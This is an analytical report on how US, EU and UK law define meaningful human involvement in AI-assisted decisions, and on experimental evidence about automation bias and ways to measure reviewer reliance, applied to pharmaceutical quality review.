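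In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO expects reviewers to have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before anyone makes a real decision and cannot directly influence a specific outcome.

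By the same reasoning, a manager who only approved the threshold for flagging deviations would not be meaningfully involved in classifying any individual deviation.

The UK test depends on what the person contributes, not just on how often they agree with the machine, which avoids one weakness of the SCHUFA test. But "meaningful" is vague, and training records do not show what a reviewer did in a given case. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said the final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

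### The EU AI Act: what the system is for

The AI Act imposes its heaviest ongoing duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this category. The first covers AI that is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a product, if the product falls under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, worker management and credit scoring, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sets out.

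Neither list includes the manufacture of medicines, so an AI use is not high-risk merely because it falls under GMP. The deviation classifier could be "critical" under draft Annex 22 on manufacturing and still fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The two labels come from different rules and have different consequences.

For a system that does fall under Annex III, Article 6(3) offers an exception. The provider, meaning roughly the developer or supplier, can avoid the high-risk label if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains, the system must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission reads narrowly. Its purpose must be to:

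- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare for an assessment that belongs to one of the listed uses.

None of this helps a system that profiles people. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes an expert's warning that an Annex III system is always high-risk if it does profiling. Suppose a drug company uses AI in recruitment. Software that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table might qualify as procedural. But if the software ranks applicants by predicted performance, it is profiling them, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter interviews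 everyone on the list.

The exception for preparatory tasks seems to conflict with SCHUFA, where the Court treated a preparatory score as a decision. For credit scores, the AI Act and the GDPR lead to similar results, because Annex III lists credit scoring and the exception does not cover systems that profile people. But more generally, whether a task is preparatory is a poor guide to how much it influences a decision. For example, summarising a batch record is preparatory, but a summary that omits a pressure drop can change the release decision.

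The law firm Freshfields reads the draft guidelines to mean that adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, though it notes that human involvement may matter under Article 6(3). Finn points out in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that human oversight is a duty under Article 14, which applies to systems that are already high-risk. If oversight took a system out of that category, a provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer be subject to it.

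Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of this tendency, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. This duty is useful, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still rely too much on the output, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

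Classification depends mainly on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission would not accept a disclaimer excluding high-risk uses if the rest of the provider's marketing promotes them. A customer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The sterile plant could do this unintentionally if it began using the classifier's results to score operators by the deviations they cause. Evaluating workers in this way is probably an Annex III use, so the plant might become the provider of a high-risk system.

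According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Legislators postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because technical standards were late, through an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

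### How the tests compare

| Test | What matters | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act, Criterion 4 | Whether the professional could review the basis of the recommendation | Professionals who could check but do not |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether the decision-maker in fact draws strongly on the output | The difference between following an output and independently agreeing with it |
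| UK Act of 2025 | Whether a person is meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Qualified reviewers who contribute little in practice, if "meaningful" is read loosely |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | What the provider intends the system to do | How people come to use the system over time |

The tests can give different results for the same workflow. Suppose the sterile plant adds the room type and the pressure log to the reviewer's screen, but after a few months the reviewers sign nearly every proposal of "minor" without looking at either. The arrangement still meets the Cures Act standard, because the reviewers can see the basis for each proposal. Under SCHUFA, the proposal is in effect the decision, because the plant draws strongly on it. A UK regulator would probably doubt that the reviewers' involvement was meaningful. The result under the AI Act stays the same, because it depends on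 the supplier's purpose for the system and not on how the reviewers behave.

In GxP terms, the AI's influence in this plant is indirect. A reviewer still makes each decision, but relies on a proposal that nobody has checked against the source evidence. SCHUFA is the best of the four tests for identifying this reliance because it depends on what people do, though the Court goes further and treats the output as the decision. The Cures Act standard is more useful when a firm designs the screen, because reviewers need to see the evidence to check it. The AI Act's test is the least informative about reliance, because a provider can apply it before any reviewer has used the system.

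### Which tests bind a drug manufacturer

None of these tests binds a manufacturer when it classifies a deviation or releases a batch. Those decisions concern products rather than a doctor's treatment of a patient or an identified person's rights, and they are not on the AI Act's lists. A firm may borrow a test by analogy for its own procedures, but a screen that would satisfy Criterion 4 does not fulfil the firm's duties under § 211.68 or Annex 11.

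Data protection law also applies to the same company when it makes decisions about people, such as trial participants, job applicants and staff. In FDA's example of Drug A, a model alone determines which participants go home after a dose. If the sponsor ran that trial in the EU or the UK, it would have to consider whether this was an automated decision that significantly affected each participant. The UK rules would be stricter if the decision used health data, because they generally prohibit solely automated decisions that use such sensitive data unless certain conditions apply.

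The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to a drug company that uses AI to select staff, or that sells a medical device with an AI safety component that falls under Annex I. US device law becomes relevant if the company gives doctors software that recommends treatments. FDA's examples of software that may be exempt include a program that advises on a prescription drug in line with its approved labelling, but the program must still let the doctor review the basis for the advice.

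## What experiments show about people reviewing AI output

The EU's draft Annex 22 would let firms test a model less if they monitor the people who use its output. Whether that protects patients depends on how often people notice a wrong output. In experiments where the output was wrong, doctors and factory workers still judged between a fifth and nearly all of the cases correctly.

### Evidence from GxP work

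No published experiment appears to have given quality or drug-safety staff AI proposals with known errors and counted how many they caught. Research on the inspection of injectable medicines mostly compares software with other methods. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023) reports that machine learning detected defects better and rejected fewer good units than conventional inspection tools. *Automated particle inspection of continuously freeze-dried products using computer vision* similarly argues for software over human inspectors. These comparisons do not show what an inspector does when the software passes a bad vial.

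*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to drug-safety work. Four trained reviewers read the notes of 160 cancer patients and judged whether immunotherapy had caused a skin reaction. Two worked by hand, and two started from a language model's yes-or-no answer with supporting excerpts. The pair using the model found 91 per cent of the reactions, compared with 79 per cent for the pair working by hand, and raised fewer false alarms.

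Each group had two people, so part of the gap may come from differences between the individuals. The results also do not separate the cases where the model was wrong. Agreement within the pairs was 93 per cent with the AI and 77 per cent without, but higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher quality, because agreement can overstate quality when several people start from the same suggestions (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*).

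Another study used the records of 355 patients to test how accurately staff, with and without an AI system, identify patients who qualify for a cancer trial, a task that feeds into a decision under GCP. Staff were 76.5 per cent accurate with the AI and 71.1 per cent accurate without it, and took between 37 and 38 minutes per record either way. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff using the AI were also more accurate than the AI alone. Parikh's *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* adds that they did worse than the AI alone in areas where the AI was right but staff were sceptical.

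The rest of the evidence comes mainly from medicine, and some of it should carry over. A doctor given an AI diagnosis and a reviewer given a proposed deviation class both have limited time to decide whether to reopen a question that seems settled. The share of errors people catch is less likely to carry over. Doctors in experiments usually get a tidy written case, while drug-safety reviewers work from reports of variable quality, as *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* describes, and the sterile plant keeps its pressure log in a separate system. Some errors may be easier to catch than those in medical experiments, because a reviewer can look up what a room number refers to, while a faint shadow on a scan may have no definite meaning. Researchers who plant errors also tend to put them in at least a quarter of cases. A working tool should err less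 often, and people may find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare.

### How often people follow a wrong output

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using language models critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI at all.

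These scores are averages over all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have without AI. Even doctors who ignored the flawed advice could have scored lower than colleagues who received correct advice.

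Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians who treat skin disease 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the texts it cited, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not add errors to the model's answers because it already made enough. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

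Physicians who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65 per cent), and those who were wrong when the model was right switched to the right answer 64 per cent of the time. So the same people trusted the model too much in some cases and too little in others. Part of the overall gain may come simply from reconsidering the question, since no group did so without the AI.

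Dratsch and colleagues had found a much larger effect in 2023, when they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the study's figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

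*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) used real AI systems, with the errors they naturally make. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards, spending about ten seconds on each. Separately, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and some also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed to the score.

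| Study and group | Correct decisions when the AI was right | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Senoner and colleagues: factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Senoner and colleagues: factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
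| Senoner and colleagues: radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Senoner and colleagues: radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

None of these figures is for people working without AI. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A mammogram rating has several categories, so a radiologist can reject one wrong category and still choose another, whereas a circuit board is either sound or defective.

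The factory result is encouraging for manufacturers, but it rests on few AI errors. The published detection rates imply that the AI was wrong on about five of the 200 boards and about five of the 50 X-rays. The researchers also excluded two workers for obvious misbehaviour because they approved every board, yet these are the kind of reviewers a drug maker would most want to know about.

### Which errors reviewers notice

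Beck and colleagues tested how well reviewers catch errors when the source evidence is on the same screen. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States online and asked each to check ten greenhouse gas figures against the original table, which was displayed alongside. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures from company reports, but the researchers had prepared them, and either four or seven of the ten were wrong.

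Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that had to be recognised by applying the definitions printed on the screen. Misclassifying a deviation is more like this last type, since the AI can quote every reading correctly in its rationale and still misapply the rule about filling rooms. Trained reviewers should catch more errors because they know their rules better than online workers who earn about two pounds for the task. But they probably also find errors of judgement harder to catch than copying errors.

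The researchers also asked some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made rejecting a figure more work than accepting it. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but their overall accuracy hardly changed. A quality procedure creates the same imbalance if it requires a written reason for changing the AI's class but none for accepting it. In the experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

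In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. Everyone in the experiment saw AI figures, so the experiment does not show how well people would have read the tables without them.

### What the output leaves out

Most of these experiments test whether people accept a wrong statement or rating, which is a different task from noticing an omission. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. Review can still help a great deal. In one study the paper cites, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

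Omissions also seem to be common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on AI summaries of patient records 147 times. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. The feedback probably understates omissions, since physicians could report only the ones they noticed.

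People do better when they examine the whole case themselves. In the X-ray experiment, the AI found five of the seven images with lesions, while the radiologists found 90.4 per cent of them on average. Even if the radiologists accepted every lesion the AI flagged, they must have found about two-thirds of those it missed. However, their published accuracy implies that they also reported lesions in roughly a quarter to a third of the clear images.

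The radiologists could do this because they saw every image, including those the AI scored as clear. Reviewers cannot do this if they see only flagged deviations or a summary.

### When people and AI do better together

Reviewers who sometimes follow a wrong output can still make fewer mistakes overall. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. They found 82.7 per cent of invasive cancers without the AI and 88.8 per cent with it. The AI by itself found 84.6 per cent. Across 312 readings of cancer slides, missed cancers fell from about 54 to 35 when the pathologists used the AI.

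The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 readings. In five of the 19, the pathologists had found the cancer when they worked without the AI. The AI probably caused these five misses, though a pathologist can also read the same slide differently on another day. In 15 readings, the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis even though the AI had correctly identified cancer, usually with high confidence. The study is small, and the 19 shared misses came from only six slides.

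Reviewers make similar gains in document work. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports that reviewers extracting facts from eye patients' records were 82.3 per cent accurate by hand and 97.1 per cent accurate with AI. On the hardest items, such as complications after surgery, the AI alone was 92.6 per cent accurate and reviewers with AI were 95.6 per cent accurate.

Other studies found that people failed to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The factory workers who saw only a score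 also did worse than the AI alone, because they overruled too many of its correct outputs. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for sound and defective boards) was 88.6 per cent, against 95.6 per cent for the AI.

Reliance may also be weaker in routine practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which doctors' notes from consultations with AI support were almost indistinguishable from notes without it. This suggests that doctors did not copy the AI's output wholesale, but a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a wrong AI assessment.

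### Expertise and time pressure

Experience reduced the effect in the mammography study, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the misleading cases correctly. Among the French pathologists, specialists in head and neck disease made less serious mistakes than their colleagues when the AI was wrong. For example, one specialist rejected the AI's diagnosis of a mild abnormality and chose a severe one, which was still wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis of cancer.

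There is less evidence for training in the use of AI. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still scored lower when given flawed advice. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether, or how much, the course helped. A firm should be careful about citing such a course as proof that its reviewers resist automation bias. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to be aware of this bias.

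*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects the use of AI advice. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with the AI's help. In 560 assisted estimates, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, 29 for the better and 38 for the worse. Harmful switches made up about 7 per cent of estimates with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed larger when time was short. The sample was too small for firm conclusions. The 7 per cent understates how much the experts relied on the AI, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and could not have misled them.

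None of these studies covers a full working day, still less months of work with a tool that is nearly always right.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Heatmaps helped the factory workers overrule the AI when it was wrong, but the radiologists overruled it slightly less often with heatmaps than without. One plausible reason is that a worker can see whether a component is missing from the coloured area, whereas a radiologist may still be unsure what a coloured shadow is. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another experiment on visual explanations, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and showing them explanations did not eliminate the effect.

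Citations can mislead in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the texts the model cited supported its answer. The texts were genuine, but the system had selected them. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a text supported the model. There were few cases, and the researchers did not randomize the citations, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. Still, the finding matters for any procedure that counts reading the AI's citations as verification, because a text on the right subject does not necessarily prove the answer.

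The deviation classifier's rationale has the same weakness, since a reviewer can confirm from the log that the pressure drop was short and still not ask which room it happened in.

Confidence scores help only if people use them. The interface showed that the AI had low confidence in all six slides behind the shared cancer misses, but less experienced pathologists still followed it. A more prominent warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the trial does not show which cues helped.

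A plant could use the same traffic light system. But if the other models are also given only the operator's report, they could make the same mistake about the room as the classifier, and the light could be green for the wrong class.

### Who judges first

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still give up a correct answer afterwards, as some of the skin specialists and tumour-cell experts did. Deciding first preserves a record of what they originally thought, which is how researchers could count these harmful switches. But a procedure also needs a rule for what justifies a change of mind.

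Few studies directly compare using AI as a first opinion with using it as a second. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI in one of these two ways. In both groups, doctors diagnosed better than those using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

In breast screening, two readers normally assess each scan. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined the effect of replacing the first reader with AI. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8 per cent against 85.0) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The odds that the second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI rather than a human. Second readers can evidently be sceptical of AI output, though they also dismissed a few cancers that the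 AI had correctly flagged.

### If the procedure says only that a qualified person reviews the output

The instruction "A qualified person reviews the output" could have applied both to the radiologists who rated a fifth of the misleading mammograms correctly and to the factory workers who caught nearly all of the AI's errors. Including it in a procedure does not justify assuming that reviewers will catch most errors, so it is a weak reason to test a model less.

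For the sterile plant, a more useful procedure would name the records that the reviewer must open, including the pressure log and the register that shows what each room is for. The reviewer would enter the room type before the AI's proposal appears, so that a fact missing from the report becomes a blank field the reviewer has to fill. The reviewer would then record a class, see the proposal, and give a reason from the records for the final class, whether or not it matches the AI's. Agreeing would take as much effort as disagreeing, which would remove the incentive Beck and colleagues observed to accept the AI's proposal.

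This design is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but none of them tested it in a drug plant. If the plant decides a full check of every report costs too much, it can fully check only those where a wrong "minor" classification could do the most harm, such as reports from the filling room. It would have to select these by room and process step, because selecting them by the AI's proposed class would leave out reports the AI had underrated.

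## Measuring whether reviewers rely on the AI

The EU's draft Annex 22 would have manufacturers monitor the people who use a lightly tested model, but it doesn't specify a measure. The most useful figure is the miss rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers sign. It is hard to obtain because it can only be calculated from cases where the AI was wrong, which are rare and unlabelled in a working system. Other figures are easier to collect, but some are weak evidence of reliance.

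### Override rate

The override rate is the number of AI outputs that reviewers changed, divided by the number they reviewed. Any system that stores both the AI's proposal and the class the reviewer signed can calculate it for each reviewer and each month with little effort.

Suppose reviewers at the sterile plant sign 1,000 deviations a year and change 20 proposals, an override rate of 2 per cent. That rate fits all of these situations:

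| Wrong proposals from the AI | Wrong proposals changed | Correct proposals changed | Wrong classes signed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 67% |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 100% |

In the first row, the AI errs 2 per cent of the time and the reviewers catch every error. In the second, it errs 6 per cent of the time and they catch a third of the errors.

A high override rate can also mislead. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was wrong in 25 per cent of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent. However, they overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 per cent, so they accepted about 61 per cent of the wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, likewise finds that rates of agreement and switching do not capture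 whether people relied on the AI appropriately. To measure that, researchers have to count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Stockton and colleagues recommend monitoring the fraction of outputs that people change, but accept that a low fraction may mean that reviewers are not catching the AI's biases or that the model fits its task better. They suggest that the firm might respond with more training or a higher autonomy stage. More training would strengthen the human check, while a higher autonomy stage would reduce it, so a firm needs other evidence before choosing between them.

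The rate also depends on what the screen shows. Amin (2026), in *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation*, describes a pilot that included a deviation classifier much like the one in the sterile plant. Hiding the model's confidence ranges raised the override rate by about 7 percentage points, and hiding the reasons for each suggestion lowered acceptance by about 11 points. The samples were small, but a plant that redesigns its screen should not mistake the resulting change in overrides for a change in the model.

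Overrides are still worth recording. If they drop suddenly after a software update, or if one reviewer never changes a "minor" rating, the quality unit has a reason to look more closely.

### Review time and access logs

Most electronic quality systems can record how long a reviewer had a deviation open and which linked records they opened. This data is strong evidence when it shows that a check did not happen. In the sterile plant, a reviewer who signed "minor" without opening the pressure log or the room register, and who had no other access to them, did not check the proposal against the source evidence. Neither did a reviewer who had a 40-page batch record open for three seconds.

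The opposite inference fails because a reviewer can open a file without reading it. *No stone unturned* reports two experiments in which people rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter T on one of the sides. When the T was present in 10 per cent of trials instead of 50, people missed it more often but spent no less time on the trials where there was nothing to find, so their search times would not have alerted a supervisor. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason in its title, and an access log would not detect mind wandering.

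Reviewers may also adapt to the measure. If the plant announces a minimum of two minutes per deviation, some reviewers will leave the window open for two minutes.

Managers like short reviews, so a firm should never report review time without an error count. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks it against the filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, corrects neither and finishes in six. Judged on time alone, the second analyst looks better, but somebody else will have to find the errors later. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors let through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. A deviation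 wrongly closed in a sterile plant could easily take longer than that, without counting any harm to patients.

### Blind re-review of a sample

A firm can measure the miss rate in real work by having a second qualified person repeat the review for a random sample of signed deviations. This person sees the operator's report and the source evidence, but not the AI's proposal or the class that the first reviewer signed. Lijo recommends the same kind of blind audit, done after the worker has finished, for studies of AI and productivity. The first reviewers do not know which decisions the firm will sample, and nobody has to alter a live record.

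For each deviation, the firm then has the class the AI proposed, the class the reviewer signed and the class the second person assigned. Once the firm has established the correct class, it can find the cases where the AI was wrong. The miss rate is the share of those cases in which the reviewer signed the AI's wrong class.

Re-review can also find omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that only redoing the work can reveal them.

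Establishing the correct class takes effort because the second person makes mistakes too. In Amin's pilot, people who classified deviations without AI agreed with the quality department's consensus 82 per cent of the time. If a re-reviewer with that record classified 200 deviations and the AI erred 2 per cent of the time, the re-reviewer would be wrong about 36 times and the AI about four. Most of the apparent AI errors would be the re-reviewer's, so a small panel should settle every disagreement from the source evidence, without knowing who or what assigned each class. This would still miss the cases in which everyone made the same mistake.

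The larger problem is that the sample will contain few AI errors. If the firm re-reviews 300 deviations and the AI errs 2 per cent of the time, it can expect six AI errors. If reviewers signed two of the six, the estimated miss rate is 33 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 78 per cent.

A reviewer who catches every error in a test may still miss errors elsewhere. A reviewer with a miss rate of *m* catches *k* errors in a row with probability (1 − *m*)^*k*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3 divided by *k*. Lijo applies the same formula to errors in AI drafts. The table shows the upper bound for reviewers who catch every error.

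| AI errors, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Deviations to re-review if the AI errs 2% of the time | If it errs 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15,000 | 60,000 |

A plant with 1,000 deviations a year would have to re-review three years' worth to find 60 errors by an AI that errs 2 per cent of the time.

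The firm could instead measure the share of all signed classes that are wrong. Every re-reviewed deviation counts towards this figure, so finding no wrong class in 300 would put its upper bound at 1 per cent. This figure arguably matters more to patients than the miss rate, but it combines the model's accuracy with the reviewers' vigilance. Those 300 deviations would contain only about six AI errors, and reviewers who caught all six could still have a miss rate of up to 39 per cent.

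### Planted errors

A firm can show reviewers proposals that it knows to be wrong and count how many they correct. If it plants 60 errors and reviewers catch them all, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.9 per cent. Sixty natural errors would give the same bound, but finding them would take three years of re-review. If reviewers miss three of the 60 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 5 per cent and the upper bound is about 12 per cent. These bounds apply to the reviewers as a group. If six reviewers share the 60 errors equally, each sees ten, and a reviewer who catches all ten could still miss up to 26 per cent of errors.

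Drug makers already test people in this way. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide, describes how firms should qualify the people who look for particles and cracks in injectable medicines. Trainees first practise on a kit with all known kinds of defect, which the firm updates with new ones from production. They then work alongside an experienced inspector, who re-inspects all their units. Finally, they inspect a qualification kit, in which they should find every critical defect and a set share of the major ones, and reject no more than a set share of good units, for example 5 to 10 per cent. They requalify at least once a year. FDA's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) takes a similar approach, and RAPS reports that it would allow only certified inspectors to do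 this work.

The limit on false rejects also matters for AI review, because a reviewer who changes every proposal catches every planted error. The test must therefore include correct proposals and count how many the reviewer changes. Repeating the test is important too. ISPE describes simple pass-fail tests of inspectors as statistically invalid, and contrasts them with methods in which each inspector repeats the inspection, generally three or ten times.

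The share of defects in the kit is a compromise. Posset and colleagues write that kits typically contain around 10 per cent defective units, because too many would bias inspectors towards rejection. An expert interviewed by PharmTech advises against a high defect rate so that the test resembles routine inspection, where inspectors typically reject 1 to 2 per cent of units. Even a good kit may therefore have five to ten times the defect rate of ordinary work.

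Candidates also know that they are taking a test. Some regulatory inspectors expect firms to test people at the end of a shift, when they are tired. Posset and colleagues doubt that this is possible, since nervousness about an exam that may decide someone's job counteracts fatigue. They rely on regular breaks instead, aiming for at least five minutes of rest after about 30 minutes of inspection. The same doubt applies to a reviewer who has been told that the deviations are a test, so the score is best read as what the reviewer can do, which may be better than what they usually do.

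Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review tools. The best tool caught 71 and the worst 30. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. The same tools would have scored better on a test without omissions. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

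*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two sources of planted errors. The firm can alter a correct AI output, which is easy but may produce mistakes the model would never make. Or it can reuse real AI errors that people corrected in the past. These are more realistic, but they are biased towards errors that are easier to notice, because somebody caught every one of them. To include harder ones, the firm should add errors that reviewers signed off on and that were found later through blind re-review, an investigation or a complaint.

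Deciding where to plant the errors is difficult in a GxP setting. Airports plant them in live work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of travellers' bags and tells screeners that the weapons are fictitious once they have found them. Screeners whose monthly score is too low have to retrain. A false image does little harm once the screener knows about it, but a firm that plants a false "minor" in a live deviation record knowingly puts a false statement in a record that the rules require to be accurate. If the reviewer signs it and the firm fails to intercept it, the test has caused an error of the kind it was meant to measure.

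The safer place to run the test is a separate copy of the system, loaded with old deviations. Amin's pilot worked this way, using 120 past deviation records in an environment that could not affect live ones. But reviewers can probably tell the copy from the real system. The plant can make this harder by using the same screens and scheduling the test within an ordinary shift at the ordinary pace. It should tell reviewers in advance that such tests take place, since secret tests would be hard to reconcile with honest records and could damage reviewers' trust in the firm.

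### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did.

People seem to miss rare targets because they become less willing to report them, not because they see less well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can distinguish a target from harmless items. They did shift the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target, and people became much readier to answer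 that nothing was there. The analysis found no sign that radiologists and airport screeners were less affected than novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

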